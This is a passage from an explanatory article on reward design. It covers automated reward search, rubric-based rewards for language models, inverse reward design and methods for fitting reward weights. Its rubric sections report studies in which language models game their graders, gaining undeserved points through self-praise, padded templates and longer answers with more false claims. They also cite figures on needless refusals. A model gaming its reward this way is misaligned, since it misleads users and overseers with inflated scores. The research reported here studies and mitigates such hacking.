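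BIRD also shows a less obvious way that human choices can survive automation. Outside the robot-arm tasks, four of the six methods choose among their candidates by the return each trained agent earns under the human-written reward. The language model never receives that reward's code, but the search keeps whatever scores well on it. If the human-written reward has a flaw, the search can select agents that exploit it, even when the new reward has different terms.

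### High scores and strange movements

The humanoid tasks contain such a flaw. The human-written reward for walking multiplies scores for posture, speed and low effort. Of the 67 humanoid policies that the raters watched, nine earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. This result alone reveals little about high-scoring policies in particular, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible. The researchers therefore wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies, so the learning algorithm can't be the only cause of the strange movements.

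Strange movement may not be a fault. A preference for a human gait is a belief about how the robot should do its task, which the textbooks would keep out of the reward. If a robot gets where it should go safely and efficiently, its owner may not care how it looks. The raters also agreed less about naturalness than about completion, with a correlation of 0.54 on the 17 clips that both rated for naturalness. A designer who adds a term for natural movement has to decide whose idea of natural to use, and people who write rubrics for language models face a similar choice. But an odd gait can be a sign of a problem that matters and that the reward doesn't measure, such as a risk of falling.

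One failure in the patient-care simulator doesn't depend on taste. A robot trained to scratch an itch earned at least 75% of the human-written reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain on a real arm. The human-written reward includes terms for contact force, so its designers had considered force. The robot scored poorly on a second reward in the same simulator, which was meant to represent the patient's preferences.

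A reviewer with only a video might miss the danger. The researchers recommend giving automated judges the measurements that matter for the task. They did this in their own two methods, ERA-U and ERA-S, which combine RDA with a few simple changes, such as showing the judge numerical data about the robot's state. The methods came first and second in the overall ranking, but neither consistently produced agents that completed the patient-care and humanoid tasks while moving naturally.

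The automated judge also made larger errors on high-scoring agents. The two raters' marks differed from the simulators' scores by about 0.23 on average, whether an agent scored low or high. The judge's average error was about the same as the raters' on low-scoring agents and slightly smaller on middling ones, but it rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring agents. A search that relies on such a judge may therefore not reliably pick out the best of its top candidates. In some clips, the camera angle hid what the judge was supposed to assess. The judge scored them anyway, and people noticed the problem only when they looked at the clips.

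## Weighted rubrics as rewards for language models

Training a language model to give medical advice poses much the same problem as training a car to drive. No formula measures good advice, so people write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item. A second language model, the grader, reads each answer and marks which criteria it meets. A program then adds up the points and divides by the total available. The result, the rubric reward, is again a weighted sum, but its terms are written criteria that a model checks.

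The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes two uses for such rewards. They allow reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, and they add information on tasks such as mathematics, where a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. Training usually compares a group of answers to the same prompt, as it did for the flowchart models.

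### Points for a medical answer

Suppose a man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for half an hour, and the rubric for the reply has four criteria, one of which is a penalty.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance at once | +10 | Yes | No |
| Explains what can cause chest pain | +3 | No | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs | +3 | No | Yes |
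| Advises him to drive himself to hospital | −4 | No | No |

One common formula adds the points for every positive criterion an answer meets to the size of every penalty it avoids, then divides by the maximum possible total, which is 20 here. The short answer, "Call an ambulance now", gets (10 + 4) / 20 = 0.7. The long one gets (3 + 3 + 4) / 20 = 0.5. An empty answer gets 4 / 20 = 0.2 because it avoids the penalty.

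Now suppose the author adds five more criteria at 3 points each, for things like defining angina and recommending exercise. The total rises to 35. The short answer still has 14 points, so its score drops to 0.40, while a long answer that covers all the new topics gets 25 / 35 = 0.71 without mentioning an ambulance. The vital criterion has more than three times the weight of any other positive one, but because the points are added together, any four of the minor criteria outweigh it.

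### OpenAI's rules for refusing

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) applied an early version of this method to safety. It split OpenAI's example policy on unsafe requests into true-or-false statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A grader estimated how likely each statement was to be true of an answer. The reward added a weighted sum of about 20 such estimates to a learned score for helpfulness.

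For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers whose ranking followed from the policy, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. A program then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the four correctly, which took a couple of minutes on a laptop. Nobody set the weights by watching a trained model. The table shows the results when researchers on the team checked the models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

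| Training | Avoids unsafe content | Answers harmless requests | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with the rules was slightly less safe than the one trained on human ratings, but it avoided most of the needless refusals. Its lead over the model in the first row is small enough to be due to chance in this test. The lead is clearer on 790 unsafe requests from real users, where an independent classifier, Llama Guard, classified 95.2% of the answers as safe, compared with 85.7% without the rules.

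The result depended on the grader's size. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, and models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

### How far physicians agree

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a test that applies rubrics to medical conversations, though researchers also use it for training. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades the responses.

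Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that agreement between physicians ranges from 55% to 75%, and that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. They analysed 60,896 judgements in which physicians marked whether an answer met one of 34 widely used criteria. Physicians who saw the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did so at random would disagree only 35% of the time.

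Little of this disagreement arises because some physicians mark more strictly than others. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in the marks and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while the rest depends on the particular case. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, although missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation.

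These figures concern whether an answer meets a criterion and don't measure whether physicians would agree on how many points the criterion is worth, which matters just as much for a reward.

### Three ways to combine the criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question with a reference answer in front of them, and labelled every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers compared three rewards:

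- a fixed list of generic criteria with equal weights
- a weighted sum of the question's own criteria, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels
- a single mark from 1 to 10 by a grader that saw all the criteria and their labels

The single mark did best overall. In relative terms, it beat a mark given without any rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Generic criteria did worse than question-specific ones, presumably because they leave out what a particular question requires.

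One published rubric suggests why a fixed sum can go wrong. It grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours, and the reference answer is about 150 mEq. Under the weights above, the criteria add up to 5.3. An answer that explains everything correctly but recommends twice that dose loses only the 1.0 for the dose and scores 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose and nothing else gets 1.0 for the dose and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, so it scores 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36. A grader that gives one overall mark can fail an answer for the wrong dose alone, but nobody can then check how it weighed the criteria.

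The weights had little measurable value in another test. Models trained without the labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench, while those trained with them scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, but training on essential criteria alone lowered the score to 34.9%. With differences this small and no repeated runs reported, the first two results show only that the weights and pitfalls brought no large benefit. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at writing pitfalls because doing so requires anticipating which mistakes a trained model will make.

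GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the main HealthBench comparison. Some of the 31% gain may therefore come from the model learning what this grader scores highly. The GPQA gain is more reliable evidence because those questions have known answers.

### Improvement outside the rubric

Other experiments find that models improve on related tasks, at least at first. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on the hard part of HealthBench, whose prompts and criteria come from a different source. GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model not used in training, each graded every test answer.

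Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger grader's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from a peak of 67.5%. By then the science model's answers were filled with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit.

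A constant difference in strictness between the two graders can't explain why one score falls while the other rises. The stronger grader could still have become less accurate as the answers grew stranger, but the templates and cut-off answers make it more likely that the answers really got worse.

Rubric training may also improve a model only on tasks similar to those it was trained on. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary rubric training on health questions raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, hardly changed (10.3 to 10.6), and its score on a writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Training on instruction-following rubrics raised the instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3 but lowered the Arena-Hard score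 to 8.5.

### Points the grader should not have given

A rubric reward can fail because the grader marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the criteria and weights favour a bad answer even when the grader applies them correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then graded the answers by the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the points the model had earned on newly met criteria was rejected by all three panel members.

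| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, well over half of what the model was learning was how to earn undeserved points. The true share may be higher, because a point counted as deserved if even one panel member approved it.

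The researchers sorted 53,447 such mistakes into three kinds. In 36%, a criterion required several things and the grader gave credit even though the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. The strong grader made about one seventh as many mistakes, with nearly the same proportion of each kind.

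Graders can also give higher scores for features unrelated to the criteria. To simulate such a bias, Wang and colleagues added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, praise for itself or a certain format. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The model rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training.

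Exploitation began anywhere between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin earlier when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, presumably because ordinary training then also made the feature more common. A bonus of 0.5 is large, since the researchers counted any answer with an unbiased score above 0.5 as a success. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how models find a bias than of how much harm a real grader's biases do.

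### Worse answers that meet more criteria

Better grading doesn't help when the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong grader to the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

Judged on a seven-point scale without the rubric, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality fell by 1.02. The drop in correctness is a flaw whatever the reader's taste, though readers who like thorough answers might forgive the length.

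The weights are a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or whether the answer avoids something undesirable. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met in the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

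This is the same problem as in the chest-pain example, on a larger scale. A rubric writer can list twenty things a good answer might mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, but about three quarters of the weight in their rubrics still rewards answers for what they include.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. The researchers didn't retrain the model with different weights, and they ran each configuration only once. The judges were language models, though they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another.

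### Whose preferences reach the model

The people who write a rubric put their preferences into the trained model, sometimes deliberately. OpenAI's policy called for refusals with a short apology and no moralising, and models trained on its rules used that style more often when they refused. Mu and colleagues preferred explicit rules partly because human raters bring in unrequested preferences. Some of their raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. People could at least object to a written rule that required this number.

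Rubrics written by language models seem to differ from physicians' rubrics mainly because they omit criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that models given no examples miss the fine-grained clinical criteria that physicians include. Even a few randomly chosen physician-written examples brought the models' rubrics closer to the physicians'.

Who writes the rubrics can have a small effect on training. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on HealthBench questions using different rubrics. The model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and the one trained on rubrics that a language model wrote with reference answers scored 35.9%. When the language model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 32.0%. But two models with the same score can differ in how cautious they are or what they recommend. A direct test would have groups with different priorities write rubrics for the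 same questions, and then compare what the trained models advise.

### Vetoes and changing rubrics

The simplest repair for the chest-pain rubric is a veto, which sets the reward to zero unless the answer tells the man to call an ambulance. The long answer's reward then falls from 0.71 to 0, because points from other criteria can no longer make up for the missing instruction. But a single grading mistake can also reduce a good answer's reward to zero, and if every answer in a group fails the veto, the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Training on essential criteria alone lowered the score in Gunjal's experiment, but that isn't a fair test of a veto, which keeps the other criteria. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to answers that meet too few of its 30 criteria, but an answer could meet enough of them and still miss the vital one.

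Rubric Dropout changes the rubric during training by ignoring a random subset of the criteria at each step. It ignores the same criteria for all answers to one prompt. On average this doesn't change the ranking of answers, but it adds noise where a lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 5 points on one criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of five. If each criterion is dropped half the time, the first lead is either 5 or 0, while the second is usually 2 or 3. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore becomes a less reliable way to gain reward.

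The table gives the stronger grader's scores for the 8-billion-parameter models on tests outside the training data.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Even the best late average, taken over steps 400 to 600, was lower than the peak without dropout. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently. If a rubric states one requirement in three ways, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a group removes them half the time. Another method, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged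 (27.0 against 28.2). Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

Random dropping can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training begins. One model writes a bad answer that earns full marks, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. Another model revises the rubric until that answer loses points, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for first drafts and 74.0% for the best competing method. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The attacks can expose only faults that the attacking model finds and a third model recognises, so a stronger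 model being trained may still find others.

*EvoLM* (2026) instead trains the rubric writer alongside the model. On one benchmark, a grader not used in training picked the better answer 62.4% of the time with these rubrics, compared with 39.7% with rubrics from a prompted model. Judging existing answers is a weaker test of the rubrics than using them to train a new model.

### Stopping with a held-out grader

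A grader kept out of training can show when to stop training. In the dropout experiment, keeping the version of the ordinary model that the stronger grader scored highest would have given 67.5 in science, 10 points more than the late average with dropout. The stronger grader costs about 20 times as much per word, so it is affordable for occasional tests but not for grading every training answer.

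Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training that doesn't need another grader. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. As the model learns the rubric, the gap between the answers' likelihood with and without it narrows. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak grader's own score gave no sign that training should stop.

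Both signals help when the grader is weak, but neither is designed to catch a bad rubric. With the strong grader, the panel's rubric score and the new signal improved until near the end of training, even though the same panel rated the answers as worse when it judged them without the rubric. Someone has to compare answers without the rubric to notice this kind of decline.

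## Treating the written reward as evidence of what was wanted

An agent normally optimizes its reward function as written. If the formula has no term for vases, the agent loses no reward by breaking one, even if the designer left vases out only because she never thought of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli, et al., 2017) proposes that the agent instead treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for.

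In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths where it can and keeping off the grass. Her test site has no lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and the robot later drives through some. A reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on the test site, so the missing penalty is not evidence that Alice considers lava harmless.

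### Working backwards from the reward

In the reward design problem, a designer looks for a reward that leads an agent to behave well by her true reward, which represents what she actually wants. Inverse reward design starts from the reward she wrote and infers which true rewards would have made it a sensible choice. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment is good by her true reward.

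Suppose the robot can reach the target on the test site by crossing 4 cells of grass or going around over 8 cells of dirt. Each dirt cell has a weight of −1. Alice gives grass a weight of −3, so the robot takes the dirt route, which returns −8 instead of −12. For simplicity, suppose also that −3 and −1 are the only grass weights she could have written, and that one of them is the weight she really wants.

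The probability that she writes reward r when her true reward is t is

P(r | t) = exp(β × G(r, t)) / Z(t)

G(r, t) is the return, measured by t, of the behaviour that r produces in the training environment. β measures how reliable the designer is. When β is 0, she picks a reward at random, and when it is high, she almost always picks one of those with the highest G(r, t). Z(t) is the sum of exp(β × G(r′, t)) over every reward r′ she could have written, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table uses β = 1.

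| True weight on grass | True return of dirt route | True return of grass route | Probability that Alice writes −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −8 | −12 | 98% |
| −1 | −8 | −4 | 2% |

Bayes' rule uses P(r | t) to find the posterior, the probability of each true reward t given what Alice wrote. The posterior is proportional to P(r | t) times the prior, the probability of t beforehand. If both weights were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of −3 is 98%.

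Without Z, the calculation would give no evidence of what Alice wanted, because the dirt route contains no grass and its true return is therefore −8 in both rows. The evidence comes from comparing this route with the one Alice could have got by writing −1.

Z is also the reason the method needs so much computation. With a dozen weights and ten possible values for each, there are 10¹² rewards in the sum, and the program has to find the robot's best behaviour under every one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of possible rewards. The other finds the robot's behaviour under the written reward, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and applies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from behaviour.

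### A weight that the evidence leaves open

No route on the test site contains lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect any return there. Alice's choice is equally likely under every lava weight, so the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. Suppose the prior allows weights of −20, 0 and +20, each with probability one third. At a new site, the straight route crosses 3 cells of dirt and 1 of lava, and the way around crosses 8 cells of dirt.

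| Route | Lava is −20 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +20 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −23 | −3 | 17 | −3 | −23 |
| Around | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average return drives through the lava, just like one that treats the missing penalty as zero. Averaging over possible rewards is the same as planning with the average reward, so the robot's uncertainty doesn't affect its route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample weights from the posterior and choose the route whose worst return across those samples is highest, which here goes around the lava.

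The worst case depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the robot measures every return relative to the straight route, which then gets 0 whatever lava is worth. The way around gets 15 if lava is −20, −5 if it is 0, and −25 if it is +20. The worst case for going around is −25, so the cautious robot drives through the lava. The researchers tried several reference points and got the best results when they compared each route with the behaviour that the written reward produces in training. In the example, this means comparing both routes with 8 cells of dirt, and the robot goes around.

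They also tried taking the worst weights separately at each step instead of once for the whole route. This is more cautious, because the worst set can differ from step to step, and it was also much more robust. A limited sample of weights may include one set that penalises lava and another that penalises another new terrain, but none that penalises both.

### Experiments in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the cells on the test maps were lava. They counted how often the robot entered a lava cell.

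In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through lava, while one that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning avoided it. In another version, two sensors agreed on every terrain during training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Rewards based on either sensor produce the same behaviour in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

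A harder version replaced the indicators with 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. The written reward gave about +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted this reward directly to the 50 numbers, the robot avoided lava almost as well as before. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to match behaviour based on the labels using a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, and the labels aren't a weighted sum of those numbers.

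The experiments confirm that the inference works as intended when its assumptions hold. But a program supplied the written rewards, so the experiments don't test whether real designers choose rewards the way the formula assumes. The map also had so little lava that the robot could usually go around it, so caution did little to hurt its performance.

### One reward for each environment

Designers usually want a single reward that works in several environments, but changing a weight to fix the behaviour in one can spoil it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment. A program then multiplies the likelihoods from all of them to get one posterior over the reward the designer wanted.

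It combines what the rewards imply about behaviour, even when their numbers are far apart. Suppose that on one map the robot can cross 4 cells of grass or go around over 8 cells of dirt. Alice wants it to take the dirt route, and she gets this by giving grass a weight of −10. On another map the way around is 14 cells long. There she wants the robot to cross the grass, and she gives grass a weight of −1.5, which works. The average of her two weights, −5.75, would send the robot around on the second map. But if her choices are reliable, the first implies that a grass cell is worse than 2 dirt cells, and the second implies that it is better than 3.5, so any weight between −2 and −3.5 works on both maps.

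Ratner and colleagues tested this with people recruited online, who set the weights with sliders. Thirty participants worked on gridworlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table without coming too close to a vase or a person. Each participant wrote both a separate reward for each environment and a single reward for all of them. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and reduced regret on new environments by 69.8%. Regret is how far the robot's return falls short of the best possible return under the true reward.

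Part of this gain might have come from the inference alone. To check, the researchers also treated the single reward as evidence and computed a posterior from it. That reduced the single reward's regret, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

In further gridworld studies, the method had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five, the participant still had to balance every terrain at once, and with two, the task was easy with or without the method. Separate rewards saved a significant amount of time when there were five environments, but not when there were three, seven or nine.

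The screen showed participants the route the robot should take, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted. In practice, designers often discover what they want while tuning, and the study leaves out that part of the work.

The researchers also had the robot maximise its average return over the posterior, because this was simple. A robot that plans this way drives through lava if none of the environments contains any, as in the earlier table. Writing separate rewards makes known trade-offs easier to state, but handling unforeseen trade-offs also requires cautious planning or better environments.

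### Looking for the environment that exposes an error

A designer can tune a reward only on the environments she has. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let a program propose the next environment from a large collection. After each round, the program updates its posterior over the true reward and picks the environment where the designer's next reward should narrow that posterior the most.

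A map gives no information about lava's weight in the reward if it has no lava, or if the lava lies far from any sensible route. A map is informative when plausible rewards lead to different behaviour on it. The current reward is often wrong on such maps, so the program tends to find failures without searching for them directly. In one proposed environment, the simulated car crashed into one of the two other vehicles on an almost empty road.

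He and Dragan first simulated designers with a known true reward. Their method led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing those where other cars and obstacles were closest. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for a car that had to merge into the left lane. The reward had six terms, such as speed, lane position and closeness to other cars. The study produced 36 designs, each of which went through four rounds in which a program proposed the most informative environments, the most crowded ones or random ones.

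The experts' true rewards were unknown, so the researchers ran seven checks in held-out environments for faults such as colliding, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards designed with the most informative environments led to the fewest faults on average. The experts also rated the car's behaviour as worse in these environments than in the crowded ones, which is the desired result of a search for errors. The seven checks did not detect some failures, such as when the car narrowly missed another vehicle.

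The result is encouraging but not firm, because it rests on only a few designs from one group of colleagues. It also depends on the collection of environments, since the program can't propose lava if nobody has put lava into the simulator. He and Dragan acknowledge that the method works best when the collection covers everything the robot will meet in use.

### Fitting the weights to comparisons

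Designers can also state their preferences by comparing runs and leave the weights to a program. Soft-TAC, which Muslimani and colleagues developed after their Lunar Lander study, looks for weights that agree with as many of these comparisons as possible. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is unsuitable for gradual adjustment because it changes only when a pair of runs switches order. Soft-TAC replaces this jump with a smooth curve:

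score = average of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs. The label y is 1 if the expert prefers the first run and −1 if she prefers the second. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. A pair therefore counts almost fully for or against the weights once the returns are far apart.

The usual alternative is the cross-entropy loss, which keeps growing as a wrongly ranked pair moves further from the right order. The steeper the loss, the more a pair changes the weights. With α at 1, the slope for a pair that is wrong by 0.1 points is 0.99 under Soft-TAC and 0.52 under cross-entropy. For a pair that is wrong by 3 points, it is 0.01 and 0.95. Comparisons that the current weights strongly contradict therefore have almost no effect under Soft-TAC. This protects against an expert's mistakes, but it could also discard a correct comparison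 about a rare crash if that comparison conflicts with many others.

In Lunar Lander, agents trained with Soft-TAC weights landed on the pad in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for cross-entropy and 100% for the simulation's own reward. The difference between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy could easily be chance. Soft-TAC did about as well as the practitioners who had seen the coefficient (63%) and significantly better than those who had not (20%), but it learned from all 148 of the expert's comparisons, while the practitioners saw only 15.

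In Gran Turismo, the researchers fitted only the weights that seemed relevant to a driving style and kept the others fixed.

| Style | Fitted weight | Default reward | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Aggressive | Collision penalty | 0.5 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Timid | Overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | Collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

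With the Soft-TAC weight on progress, the average lap took 270.7 seconds, compared with 276.0 with the default. The aggressive drivers collided more often than drivers trained on the default reward, without finishing significantly higher. The timid ones collided less and finished lower. Soft-TAC can evidently turn comparisons into distinct styles. But the researchers ranked the runs by lap time or by measured behaviour such as collisions, so the experiment did not test whether people can convey a style through their judgements.

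### From objectives to terms to weights

Soft-TAC starts with a given list of terms. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a process that also produces the list.

The designer first writes down everything she wants and asks why each item matters. "Avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes," for example, are both ways to spend less money. She then finds something measurable for each underlying aim, such as the cost of the trip in dollars.

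The next step removes redundant measures. The designer draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects and gives each measure a cost, such as that of the sensor it requires. A measure is covered if she includes it in the reward, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measures that covers everything she cares about. Suppose distance and speed determine both the duration of a trip and its fuel use. If distance and speed cost 1 each, and duration and fuel use cost 2 each, the algorithm selects distance and speed.

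This avoids counting the same result twice, but it can lead the designer back to rewarding a method. Duration is distance divided by speed, and no weighted sum of distance and speed can reproduce it. Going from 60 to 120 km/h saves half an hour on a 60 km trip and half a minute on a 1 km trip, yet a term for average speed adds the same reward to both. The definition of coverage allows this, so the designer should check that a sum of the selected terms can still express what she wants.

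The last step sets the weights by asking someone to choose between imagined runs. Suppose there are two terms, time and money, and a minute is worth something between $0 and $16. The first question is whether a trip that is ten minutes shorter is worth an extra $80. The answer shows whether a minute is worth more or less than $8, which halves the range. Each further question halves it again, so four questions narrow it to $1 and ten to less than 2 cents.

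With n terms, the possible weights form a region in n dimensions, and each answer rules out part of it. The methods that Shi and Knox adopt need O(n log κ) questions, meaning that the number grows at most in proportion to n log κ. Here κ = nR/ε, where R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept. With ten terms, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 1,000. Making the result ten times as precise raises κ to 10,000 but increases log κ by only a third.

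Shi and Knox support the framework with proofs and cite known results for the number of questions, but they report no experiments with people or trained agents. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the closest test. They also fit weights to comparisons of imagined runs, but choose their terms and questions differently. When a language model answered the questions using a realistic description of the aims, the results were uneven. For one insulin reward, the fitted weights had an alignment coefficient of 0.85 with the known reward, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly. For one pandemic reward, the figures were −0.43 and −0.37, so both methods ranked more pairs of runs wrongly than correctly.

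### Features that nobody listed

Reweighting can't make up for a missing term, whichever of these methods sets the weights, but inverse reward design offers a partial remedy. In the harder version of Lavaland, the robot had no indicator for lava, but lava produced unusual numbers in its observations. Many rewards that fitted the training map equally well assigned different values to those numbers, so the robot kept away. This works only if the sensors respond differently to lava and some reward under consideration comes close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the method to fail if the robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, because a weighted sum of the three is unlikely to capture what Alice wants.

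The true reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum, though. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) asked simulated designers only about simple weighted sums and still inferred a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. The inference depends on the behaviour the designer selects, so the inferred reward need not have the same form as the one she writes, but the data must still include the interacting features.

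The method of He and Dragan relies on the designer to notice when a term is missing. When an unusual environment leads her to add one, the program recalculates the posterior from all her earlier rewards with the new term included. If runs from earlier rounds contain the new feature, they are evidence about its weight. Ratner and colleagues' method has no such step, although a designer who works on one environment at a time may find it easier to notice a missing term.

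Comparisons of recorded runs can hint at a missing term. Suppose an expert repeatedly prefers a slower run because the faster one breaks a vase. No sensible weight on time fits these choices, and under Soft-TAC they soon have almost no influence on the fit. Muslimani and colleagues count this as an advantage when hidden context explains a choice. They assume that the given features are sufficient, and their proof that the best weights rank every pair correctly depends on this assumption. A designer who can't be sure the features are sufficient should look through the comparisons that the fitted weights get wrong before treating them as noise.

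Shi and Knox address the problem earlier, by deriving the reward terms from aims. Asking why each aim matters may well bring up things that a borrowed reward leaves out. But once the list of terms is fixed, each imagined run is described only by its total for each term. If no term covers breaking a vase, the person answering the questions never gets a chance to object to it.

### A designer who doesn't fit the model

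Inverse reward design infers a designer's aims from a model of how designers choose, so its conclusions depend on how accurate that model is. In the grass example, the posterior probability is 98% with β = 1 but 60% with β = 0.1. The experiments don't provide a way to measure β for a real person.

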